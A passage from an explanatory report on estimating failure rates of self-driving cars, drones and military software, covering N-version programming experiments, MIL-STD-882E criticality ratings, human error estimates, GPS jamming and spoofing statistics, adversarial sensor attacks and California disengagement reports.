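Configuration accounts for about a quarter of all the bugs but one in 28 of the driving bugs. The ranking of components changes less between the two groups. Planning, the part that chooses the car's path and speed, has 27% of all the bugs and 64% of the driving bugs. Garcia and colleagues point out that research on testing self-driving software had concentrated on object detection instead, so their count is useful for deciding where to look for bugs.

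Even the last column does not show shares of failures. If these bugs resemble Adams's, a few of the 140 would cause most of the failures, and the study does not show which. Nobody recorded how many hours the cars drove with each bug present, and some bugs may have caused no failures before a developer noticed them in the code.

The count also depends on where developers look for bugs. Apollo had 100 driving bugs and Autoware 40, but Garcia and colleagues warn that Apollo's developers may have put more effort into finding them. Only five bugs were explicitly linked to safety or security in the record, probably because developers rarely wrote down such links. The study counts changes to code, so it gives little information about how often a trained network misinterpreted camera images.

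### When separate programs share mistakes

Voting between separately written versions of a program works as well as the simple calculation suggests only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson used their programs to test that assumption.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. In a test on a million inputs, six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once.

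The programmers made the same mistakes independently. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can make their results differ on a computer. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and whenever the second version failed, the first did too. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

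Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small program and did not claim that voting is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They asked each of 23 models to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those then processed a million further inputs without failing. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

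The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many agents that were asked to find the smallest circle containing three points instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Changing the language or the model did not remove the overlap in mistakes.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, and the average per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. Hardly any group was near that average. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed 416 times on average, with a maximum of 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one version made, but in nearly all the failing groups at least two members probably had the same defect, which voting did almost nothing to correct. If three versions that each fail on 419 inputs in a million did so independently,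 the majority would be wrong only about once in two million inputs.

### Why the Pentagon grades software by control

*System Safety* (2012), the Department of Defense standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, tells engineers deciding whether a weapon is safe enough to field not to rely on a failure probability for its software. They rate a hardware hazard by its severity and probability, but the department considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine. It says this probability cannot come from historical data, because most programs are written for one application.

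Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control that the software has. Each combination has a criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Degree of software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can step in safely in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: there is time for a person or another mechanism to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
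| Redundant: several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software only informs a person's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much work the developers must do, which the standard calls the level of rigor. At index 1, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing.

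Software that recognises enemy radars from their pulses has index 1 if it launches a missile by itself and a mistake could kill people. If the same code only suggests targets to an officer who has time to check them by other means, it could have index 3, and nobody would have to analyse the code. The code would have the same bugs in both cases, and the same inputs would trigger them.

If the developers of index 1 software skip some of the work, the department records the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the high risk.

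The department is right that one program's record is weak evidence about another's, and that testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates. But its statement about historical data is too sweeping, because the record of a program that has run unchanged for thousands of hours in the same conditions can be used to put an upper limit on its failure rate. The index controls the work that goes into software, not the result, so two programs with the same index and complete paperwork could differ a hundredfold in how often they fail. The department states that the matrix is not an assessment of risk, so engineers should add test results and field data wherever they can get them.

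The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, is still in force with one amendment. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the current version. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the change was part of a Pentagon plan to reduce harm to civilians, and that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition, MIL-STD-882F. No published 882F has been found, and an Air Force test centre's safety rules of May 2026 still cite the amended 882E.

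### The probability of a human error

When software has less than full control, a person often has to catch its mistakes, so engineers also need to know how reliable people are. A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. If planners type 10,000 sets of coordinates and get 30 wrong, the probability is 0.003 per set.

*The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), which sets rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex test centre, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at 0.001 to 0.1, without citing a source. Designers who use human action as a main safeguard therefore cannot claim one of the lowest accident probabilities, however good the rest of the system is. The range is too wide to show which of two tasks is safer.

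The best-known method for a more specific estimate is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which they wrote for nuclear power plants. An analyst could apply it to the planning of a drone mission like this, with invented numbers:

1. *Break the task into steps and list the possible errors.* The planner could mistype a coordinate or forget to load the terrain map.
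2. *Look up a basic probability for each error.* Say that these are 0.003 and 0.001.
3. *Adjust for the working conditions.* Under time pressure both double, to 0.006 and 0.002.
4. *Allow for recovery.* A colleague checks the plan and misses one error in ten.
5. *Combine the steps.* The chance that a bad plan gets through is (0.006 + 0.002) × 0.1 = 0.0008, or one plan in 1,250.

The fourth step assumes that the colleague checks independently. If she sits next to the planner and trusts him, she will probably miss more errors, and the two can fail together like two navigation sources on one power supply. In Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence, a probability N becomes (1 + N)/2, which raises her chance of missing the error from 0.1 to 0.55. About one plan in 230 is then wrong, more than five times as many as before.

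The handbook's tables rest partly on expert judgement, and data from nuclear control rooms may not apply to drone operators. The better way to test such methods is to predict which errors people will make and then watch them work.

### Predictions against real crews

An international project tested methods of human reliability analysis (HRA) in the Halden reactor project's control-room simulator in Norway. Forester, Dang and colleagues (2014) summarise it in *The International HRA Empirical Study*. Licensed crews from a nuclear plant handled simulated accidents. Before seeing the results, teams of analysts used different methods, including THERP, to predict how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions.

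In one accident scenario, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and each of 14 crews had to find and isolate the leaking generator within a set time. One crew was too slow. In a harder version, a broken steam line hid the usual signs of the leak, and 7 of the 14 were too slow. The crews had the same training and the same goal, so the increase in failures came almost entirely from the situation.

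The analysts' probability estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. Many teams could tell hard actions from easy ones to some degree, but their methods were worse at explaining why crews struggled, and the teams tended to underestimate how hard the most difficult actions were.

Fourteen crews are too few to check small error probabilities. If none of them failed on an action, its error probability could still be as high as 19%, with 95% confidence, so the results cannot show whether a prediction of 0.01 or one of 0.0001 is more accurate. The results can be used to rank actions by difficulty, and predictions from THERP or a similar method can probably be trusted for that too, but not for much more.

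### How many drone accidents are human error?

Accident reviews take the opposite approach and start with failures. For military drones, their answers range from about a fifth to more than two-thirds.

In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004), Kevin Williams reviewed US Army, Navy and Air Force accidents for the Federal Aviation Administration. Human factors played a part in 21% to 68% of accidents, depending on the type of aircraft. An accident could fall into several categories, and "human factors" included badly designed alarms and displays as well as slips by the operator. For most types of aircraft, mechanical and electrical failures were more common than human factors.

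*Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, 2006) found human causes in 133 of 221 accidents, or 60%. It used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the organisation. Inadequate training by a squadron or a confusing control station screen therefore counts as a human cause. The Pentagon's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Reliability Study* (2003), by contrast, assigned each failure to only one category and attributed 17% of failures to human and ground causes.

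The reviews covered different aircraft and years, so definitions do not explain the whole gap. But the definition can change how even a single accident is classified. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado followed their procedures, so they made no "human error" under the decision rules proposed earlier. Under HFACS, the same event would be a human-factors accident, because HFACS also covers the crew's training and doctrine. Quoting "60% human error" from the 2006 study would also be wrong, since many of the 133 accidents involved decisions made long before anyone operated the aircraft.

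### Does "human error" hide bad design?

Many specialists in human factors think the phrase "human error" does more harm than good. After the Second World War, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied 460 cases of "pilot error" and found that many pilots had confused one control with another. In some bombers, the switches for the flaps and landing gear looked alike and were close together, so pilots who had just landed sometimes retracted the wheels. Giving the controls different shapes did more to prevent this than telling pilots to be careful. When different people keep making the same mistake with the same equipment, the equipment has something close to a systematic fault.

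In April 2006, a Predator B drone flown by the US border service crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had frozen, so he switched control to the camera operator's console. After the switch, a lever that had adjusted the camera's iris controlled the engine's fuel, and its position cut off the fuel. The National Transportation Safety Board named the pilot's failure to follow the checklist, which told him to match the levers before switching, as the probable cause. It also listed the repeated, unresolved console freezes.

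Critics of the phrase would say that someone was bound to make a mistake eventually with a lever that had two such different functions. Williams made a similar point two years before the crash. He thought analysts could have anticipated many drone accidents by studying the interfaces and procedures.

The counterargument is that design isn't solely to blame either. The checklist existed because people knew about the problem, and a pilot who followed it would probably have kept the engine running. Some operators also knowingly break rules. And if investigators traced every accident back to a bad decision by a designer, manager, mechanic or operator, they would classify every accident as human error, and the category would no longer distinguish between causes. Whoever is at fault, engineers still need to know how often operators make mistakes to decide whether a second check is worth having.

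Both the design and the crew can contribute to an error, and an experiment can often show how much each contributes. Suppose that trained crews switch consoles 400 times in a simulator with the shared lever and cut off the fuel 12 times, but do so only twice in 400 switches with separate levers. The error probability falls from 3% to 0.5%, so the new design would prevent about ten of every twelve errors, and a checklist or an automatic warning would have to address the other two.

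## Jamming, spoofing and other causes chosen by an opponent

Five of the eleven causes of failure that the US Department of Defense lists are deliberate acts of an opponent: jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attack or supply-chain infiltration, and other countermeasures. A defence against these may stop working because the opponent can study it and try something else, whereas a design fix such as separate levers for the fuel and the camera would keep preventing accidents as long as crews used them. Engineers can measure a good deal about such attacks, but the opponent decides how often they happen.

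### Recognising an attack in a log

Most attacks can be mistaken for breakdowns. To tell them apart, an analyst can start by checking whether the problem affected only one machine or everything in one place.

- *Jamming* drowns a signal, so the receiver stops giving a position, its measured noise level jumps, and other machines nearby lose the signal at about the same time. A broken receiver affects one machine and usually stays broken when the machine moves away.
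- *Spoofing* imitates a signal, so the receiver looks healthy, but its position disagrees with the motion sensors, its clock shifts, or its track implies an impossible speed.
- *Decoys* imitate a target, so the log may look perfect, with working sensors and a confident identification. The analyst needs a second kind of sensor or an inspection of the object.
- *Supply-chain tampering* happens before delivery, so failures tend to cluster in one batch. A bad production run gives the same pattern, so somebody has to compare the part with a trusted sample.

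EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, applies rules like these to the position reports that airliners broadcast. Each report includes a score from 0 to 11, where 11 means the position is accurate to within 7.5 metres and 0 means it could be off by more than 20 nautical miles. EASA sets the boundary between good and bad scores at 7. It treats bad scores as possible jamming only if several aircraft in the same area have them and each aircraft had sent good scores for long enough earlier in the flight. The second condition excludes most aircraft that took off with faulty equipment. To detect spoofing, EASA looks for pairs of positions that no aircraft could physically have flown between.

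These rules can still misidentify the cause. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists solar storms and reflected signals as other causes of lost or false positions. It also reports, from a sample of about 370,000 flights, that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. In the log, an aircraft that still has no position half an hour after leaving the area of interference looks much like one with a broken receiver.

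Intent is even harder to establish. In March 2021, maintenance workers on a private yacht in the Netherlands accidentally switched on a jammer meant for paparazzi drones. It affected 93 aircraft, according to slides from ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency. This was technically jamming, but nobody was attacking the aircraft. The decision rule proposed earlier requires a hostile transmission, so a coder would have to file these 93 cases under communications degradation.

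### Attempts, deceptions and failures

For one type of attack, the failure rate is the earlier split by condition with one more step:

failures per mission = a × d × f

Here a is the number of attempts per mission, d is the chance that an attempt deceives or blinds the sensor, and f is the chance that the system then fails. If the imaginary weapons drones meet a spoofer on 5% of missions, 40% of the targeted receivers accept the false signal, and 20% of the deceived drones fail, the failure rate is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.004, or four failures per 1,000 missions.

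A laboratory can measure d for any attack that the testers know how to carry out. Measuring f requires testing the whole system, including its backup sensors and any crew, in a good simulator or on a test range. No laboratory can measure a, because it depends on how many transmitters the opponent owns, where they are, and whether the opponent thinks the attack is worthwhile.

Military testers already divide the problem in a similar way. The US Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) tells them to examine susceptibility (including whether the system can avoid being engaged), then vulnerabilities, then recoverability. They must use live threats and the latest intelligence so that the test attacks resemble an enemy's.

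Records from ordinary operation tend to combine the first two factors. A receiver that resists a spoofer often logs nothing unusual, so the statistics measure a × d. If airlines fitted better receivers, the recorded rate of interference would fall even if every transmitter kept running.

### Interference with airliners

The most useful series on GPS loss comes from aircraft recorders, so it doesn't depend on pilots filing reports. IATA gives 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Altogether, the airlines in its programme had about 1.5 million losses on 30.7 million flights.

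Interference is much more common in some regions. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reproduces data from Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden. In the six flight regions covered, interference affected about 7.5% of flights in May 2024 and 27.4% in April 2025, and more than 42% in some of the regions. The countries traced the signals to sites in Russia by triangulation.

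Pilots report only a small part of GPS interference. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) compares reports with recordings for January 2023 to September 2024 and finds about a hundred times as many recorded losses per flight as reported events. Benoit Figuet, a Swiss researcher who tracks interference, told CNN that it affects around 900 flights a day (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 (IATA, 2026), or about 106,000 a day, so his estimate would be a little under 1% of flights.

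| What was counted | Where and when | Per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Events that crews reported (Faqir) | Worldwide, January 2023 to September 2024 | 0.77 |
| of which spoofing | Same | 0.21 |
| Affected flights (Hunt) | Worldwide, 2026 | about 8 |
| Recorded GPS losses (IATA) | Airlines in the programme, 2025 | 57.1 |
| Recorded GPS losses (Faqir) | Airlines in the programme, January 2023 to September 2024 | 79.85 |
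| Affected flights (ICAO) | Six flight regions around the Baltic, April 2025 | 274 |

The Baltic rate is more than 350 times the worldwide rate of crew-reported events. Part of the difference is due to geography, and part to whether flights or losses are counted, since one flight can lose the signal several times. But some figures are hard to reconcile. The Baltic regions alone had 41,282 affected flights in April 2025, or nearly 1,400 a day, which is more than Figuet's estimate for the whole world a year later. He and the Baltic states probably use different criteria. Faqir's recorded rate is also well above IATA's later figures for 2023 and 2024, although both come from the same programme. European officials still lack a common rule for when an episode of interference begins and ends. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences*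 (2026) sets 2026 as the date for writing one.

Reports are a particularly poor guide to trends. IATA says that reported jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025 and reported spoofing by 193%, while its recorded rate of GPS losses rose by 43%. The number of jamming reports could now fall even if jamming doesn't, because EASA lets airlines stop reporting jamming that had no effect on safety, though it still wants all spoofing reported. According to the RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, and the true number may be 50 times higher.

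The missing reports are probably not a random sample. In Faqir's data, recorders picked up about six times as many ground-proximity warnings per flight in cruise as crews reported. For GPS losses, the ratio was about a hundred to one. Crews seem more likely to report events that alarmed them, so less than a quarter of spoofing may happen during approach.

These rates are hard to predict even when the counts are large. Interference affected 23,438 flights around the Baltic in January 2025. A Poisson model would give a 95% interval of about 300 flights either side of that count, but April's count was almost 18,000 higher than January's. Seasonal traffic may explain some of the increase, but most of it must come from changes in transmitter activity. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) describes a similar jump in Latin America and the Caribbean from September 2025,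 and relates it to military operations and to governments protecting important people and sites from drones. Even perfect records up to August would have given an analyst no statistical reason to expect that jump.

For airliners, f is very small if failure means an accident. At IATA's 2025 rate, 38.7 million flights would have had about 2.2 million GPS losses. Even if interference had caused all 51 of that year's accidents, there would have been only one accident per 43,000 losses. Pilots can fall back on radar, inertial navigation and ground beacons. A small drone with only a satellite receiver could have the same a and d but a far higher f.

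The value of f can also change. False signals can set off a "pull up" warning in an aircraft flying at a safe height, and Ron Hay, the president of the international pilots' federation, told CNN that such warnings were becoming normal. He fears that pilots will lose trust in the system. If they do, spoofing will also make a genuine terrain warning less likely to prevent a crash, and an investigator may then classify the crash as human error.

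Most of these airliners are unintended victims. IATA considers military forces the most significant source of deliberate interference, and much of it is aimed at drones. The operators have little reason to respond when an airline buys a better receiver. Figures from civil aviation are therefore reasonable for estimating the risk to a delivery drone in the same airspace, but poor for estimating the risk to a weapon that the jammers are trying to stop.

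### Drone losses in Ukraine

The figures for drones that are the intended target are much rougher. *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 report by Watling and Reynolds for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month. UAS Vision reported that this figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers. *Meatgrinder* also estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front.

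Watling and Reynolds's figure of 10,000 drones lost a month is easy to misquote as the number lost to jamming, because it appears in a passage on electronic warfare that does not divide the losses by cause. The passage also does not give the number of flights, so the loss rate cannot be calculated from it. Ukraine would have lost half of its drones if it flew 20,000 missions a month, but one in twenty if it flew 200,000. A one-way attack drone is also lost when its strike succeeds, so the figure may include missions that worked.

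Later estimates are given as a share of the drones used. *Engines of war* quotes RUSI's finding that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view strike drones, which a pilot steers by video, fail to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the target's location. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a later RUSI estimate that around 10% of the drones that have to get through those defences reach their targets. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia often loses more than 75% of its Shahed long-range attack drones.

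These percentages don't separate jamming from gunfire, bad piloting or flat batteries, so they only set an upper limit on failures caused by jamming. If 70% of drones miss their targets, jamming causes at most 70 failures per 100 missions, but it might cause only 10.

For decoys there is something closer to an attempt rate. According to Militär Aktuell, an Austrian defence magazine, around half of the long-range drones Russia sends at Ukraine are dummies without warheads. These dummies also complicate Russia's loss rate, because one that uses up an interceptor missile has done its job and should not be counted as a failure.

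Both sides keep changing the conditions behind these numbers, so a loss rate from one season may be badly out of date by the next. RUSI describes how Russia's Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone operators and electronic-warfare systems and exploit temporary gaps in air defence. CSIS reports that, starting in September 2024, Russia raised its Shahed launches from about 200 a week to more than 1,000, and that Ukraine came to rely more on electronic warfare to make them less accurate.

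### Controlled attacks on lidar and road signs

Researchers have mostly measured how often attacks on self-driving cars succeed, and they know much less about how often anyone attempts one. Two papers from 2025 show how much the measured success rate depends on the test.

The first concerns lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Earlier experiments had fooled lidars in controlled settings but had not shown whether the attack would work on a car at speed. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, tried it on moving vehicles, including one running a popular self-driving program. They made objects disappear from the lidar's data in at least 96% of attempts against a car driving at 60 km/h, and showed that an attack could start from 110 metres away. For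 this equipment, d can be close to 1. But 96% is the success rate of skilled attackers who knew the timing of the target's scans and had prepared their own equipment for it.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars with attacks that academics had developed against research models. Some of the altered signs fooled a particular function of a particular system every time, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested.

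Wang and colleagues think that memory is a major reason. Many commercial systems retain a sign once they have detected it, even if the camera then loses sight of it, so an attacker trying to hide a stop sign has to hide it in every frame. If a sign is in view for 20 frames and an alteration hides it in 90% of them, the chance of hiding it throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, assuming that the frames are independent. Consecutive frames look alike, so they aren't independent, but the direction of the effect is the same. Memory makes it easier for an attacker to get a false sign accepted. If the system accepts a sign after one detection, a fake that works in only 10% of frames would be accepted about 88% of the time over the same 20 frames.

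So a success rate per frame can greatly overestimate or underestimate d for the car. Neither experiment gives a crash rate, because f also depends on whether a map, another sensor or a driver catches the mistake, and on whether anything is crossing the road.

### Cox's objection to multiplying

Security agencies have a similar formula: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack (a in the notation above), vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds (d × f), and consequence is the damage. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008).

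One of his objections is that the factors are correlated, so multiplying their averages gives the wrong product. Suppose half of an army's drones have old receivers, which a spoofer deceives 40% of the time, and half have new ones, which it deceives 10% of the time. The average is 25%, so the formula predicts 25 deceptions from 100 attempts. But an enemy who can tell the drones apart will attack only the old ones and deceive 40.

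Cox also argued that separate risks don't simply add up. If two drones are bringing back copies of the same photographs, the mission fails only if both are lost, and a separate score for each drone cannot show this. He considered the numbers themselves subjective and ambiguous, especially those for threat. An attacker's plans depend on what the attacker knows, including things about the defence that the defender may not know.

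The most important objection for failure rates is that threat changes with vulnerability. If a defender ranks attacks by their scores and spends money on the highest, the attacker will change tactics and the scores will be out of date. Cox concluded that such scores cannot be relied on to allocate a defence budget well.

### When the attacks move

Suppose the imaginary weapons drones fly 1,000 missions a month and the enemy can make 100 attacks. The enemy can spoof a drone's satellite navigation, which makes the drone fail in 30% of attempts, or set up decoys, which make it fail in 28%. At first the enemy mostly uses spoofing. The army then buys receivers that cut the success rate of spoofing to 3%.

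| | Spoofing attacks | Decoy attacks | Failures from spoofing | Failures from decoys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new receivers | 80 | 20 | 24 | 5.6 | 29.6 |
| Forecast, if the attacks stay the same | 80 | 20 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| After the enemy switches | 0 | 100 | 0 | 28 | 28.0 |

The forecast fall was 73%, but the actual fall is 5%. All the laboratory measurements behind the forecast were correct, and the new receivers work as advertised. The error came entirely from assuming that *a* would stay the same.

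The monthly report by cause would also be misleading. The target-recognition software is as good as it was before, but a reader who saw that spoofing had vanished and failures from decoys had risen fivefold might conclude that it had got worse. To avoid this mistake, the army has to record how many decoys its drones met as well as how many fooled them.

The example assumes that switching is free and that the enemy notices the new receivers. Real opponents need time, money and trained people to change methods, so a defence can help for months. It can also force them to use a more expensive attack. If each decoy cost twice as much as a spoofing attempt, the same budget would pay for fewer attacks and the total would fall further. The simple product is still a fair approximation when the attacker is not targeting the system, as with most airliners.

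### Measuring a defence against someone who adapts

*Worst-case testing* omits *a*. The testers assume that an attack will happen, try each kind they know, and report the highest failure probability. In the example, this falls only from 30% to 28% when the army buys the new receivers, which accurately measures the benefit. If the same money could instead have reduced the failure probability for each route to 15%, the worst case would have halved. The result covers only the attacks that the testers tried, and it can lead an army to spend heavily against an attack that no enemy would bother to use.

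A variant is to report how strong an attack the system can withstand. The Pentagon's testing manual calls for identifying the thresholds in the operating environment up to which a system works "at a stated likelihood of success". A statement such as "the drone completes 90% of its missions up to this jamming power" remains true whatever the enemy decides to do, and commanders can compare it with what they know about the jammers in the area.

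*Red-team success per unit of effort* measures how hard an attack is. A red team is a group that plays the enemy. If it defeats the old receivers 20 times in 40 working days and the new ones four times in the same time, the average effort per success has risen from two days to ten. That increase helps predict whether an opponent would switch to another attack, which a success rate per attempt does not. If the team never succeeds in 60 days, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one success per 20 days.

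That limit assumes a constant rate, but the rate can rise as people learn. A team may spend 59 days finding a weakness and then use it every hour, so testers should record the time to the first success separately from the time for each repeat. The result also depends on the team's skills and the documents it had, and a national intelligence service might need a tenth of the time.

*Game-theoretic estimates* calculate a from the opponent's interests. Say each drone can carry either the new receiver or an improved target recogniser, because of weight. The enemy knows how many drones have each but can't tell which is which. An attack then causes a failure with these probabilities:

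| | Enemy spoofs | Enemy uses decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Drone has the new receiver | 3% | 28% |
| Drone has the improved recogniser | 30% | 4% |

Let q be the share of drones with the new receiver. The enemy will choose whichever attack works more often, so the army does best by making the two equal:

1. Spoofing succeeds with probability 0.03q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.30 − 0.27q.
2. Decoys succeed with probability 0.28q + 0.04(1 − q) = 0.04 + 0.24q.
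3. Setting these equal gives q = 0.26/0.51, or about 51%.
4. Either attack then succeeds about 16% of the time.

The failure rate would be 28% if every drone had the new receiver and 30% if every drone had the improved recogniser. Mixing the equipment nearly halves the number of failures without improving either device. But if the enemy learns to tell the drones apart, by radar or from a captured delivery list, they can choose the right attack for each one, and the failure rate rises to about 29%.

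The calculation also assumes that the enemy wants as many failures as possible and knows the same four percentages as the army. An enemy who believes that spoofing still works, or who is saving a new method for a more important day, will behave differently. The 16% is therefore more useful for deciding what equipment to buy than for predicting next month's losses. It also goes out of date, so the Pentagon's manual requires programmes to say how they will re-evaluate a system in service as the system and the threats change.

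## What records of vehicles and robots show

Most self-driving cars and survey robots don't face an enemy who keeps changing tactics, so their past failures should be a better guide to future ones. The best-known public records of such failures come from California, where companies testing self-driving cars have had to report how often the cars left autonomous mode. Several research teams have used these "disengagement" reports to work out which causes are most common, but reached quite different answers.

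### California's disengagement reports

Companies have to report a disengagement when the technology fails or when the test driver has to take control to keep the car operating safely. In practice, each company decides which takeovers meet that description, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Waymo, for example, simulates what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened, and leaves out takeovers where nothing bad would have happened. If its drivers took over 1,000 times and 950 of those takeovers proved unnecessary in simulation, Waymo would report 50, while a company with identical cars and no simulator might report all 1,000.

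The company also reports the cause of each disengagement. The form from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has a blank field for the facts behind it, but no list of categories. Safety drivers fill in the field using prompts their employer writes, so the same phrases recur. The 8,216 reports for 2022 contain only 238 different descriptions, and the 6,562 for 2023 contain only 304. Drivers started about 86% of these disengagements, some purely out of caution, because they were instructed to take over if they had any doubt.

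California is moving away from these reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records stakeholders' argument that companies were reporting too many routine events unrelated to safety. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department supported replacing the reports. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, lists the data it now wants: system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Whether a company must report system failures depends on its type of permit and on whether the car needs a driver, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

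The change should remove many needless takeovers from the record, but it could also remove useful ones. An analysis of the 2021 reports, summarised by Khan and colleagues, attributed 69% of disengagements to "functional insufficiencies", in which nothing had broken but the system's specification or performance was not good enough. It attributed only 14% to faults such as a software crash. If companies interpret "system failure" to mean only such faults, they will stop reporting most of what they used to record.

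### Four studies with four leading causes

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues examined 5,328 disengagements over 1,116,605 miles between September 2014 and November 2016. To classify the causes, they used a program that matched each disengagement's description against a dictionary of phrases. They attributed 64% to machine learning, mainly in perception (detecting what is around the car), and about 34% to the computing system, which included sensors and ordinary software.

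In *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) trained a language model on descriptions labelled by three student workers and used it to analyse disengagement reports from 2014 to 2020. They attributed more than 75% of disengagements to errors in perception, localisation, planning and control. That figure includes a vaguer category called "system general", and without it the share is 65%.

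Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, classified 39,273 disengagements from 2018 to 2022. Khan and colleagues read every distinct disengagement description from 2022 and 2023 and sorted them by the function that failed. They attributed 24% of the cases with a known cause to prediction (judging what other road users will do), 21% to planning, 17% each to perception and to the system's hardware and software, 11% to control, 9% to localisation (working out where the car is) and 1% to causes outside the driving system. The counts in their tables instead give 20% for planning and 12% for control, and the comparison below uses those figures.

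| Cause | Banerjee and colleagues, 2014–2016 | Zhang and colleagues, 2014–2020 | Kohanpour and colleagues, 2018–2022 | Khan and colleagues, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 44% | 14% | 10% | 17% |
| Prediction | Under planning | No category | No category | 24% |
| Planning | 20%, with control | 23% | 17% | 20% |
| Control | Under planning | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| Localisation | Under hardware and software | 3% | No category | 9% |
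| Hardware and software | 34% | 10% ("system general") | 2% | 17% |
| Surroundings and other road users | Mostly under perception | 6% | 16% | 1% |
| The test driver | No category | 16% | 39% ("operator takeover") | Left out |

The leading cause of failure is perception in one study, control in another, the operator in a third, and prediction in a fourth. "Operator takeover" is hardly a cause, since the term only means that the operator took over.

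Khan and colleagues caution that their categories mostly describe functional insufficiencies rather than root causes. A report that the car wrongly predicted a cyclist's path identifies the function that produced a bad output. A reader can't tell from it whether the training data included too few cyclists, a van hid the bicycle, or a programmer made a mistake. In the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, the report describes an error inside the system but not the fault that caused it.

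### Why the shares differ

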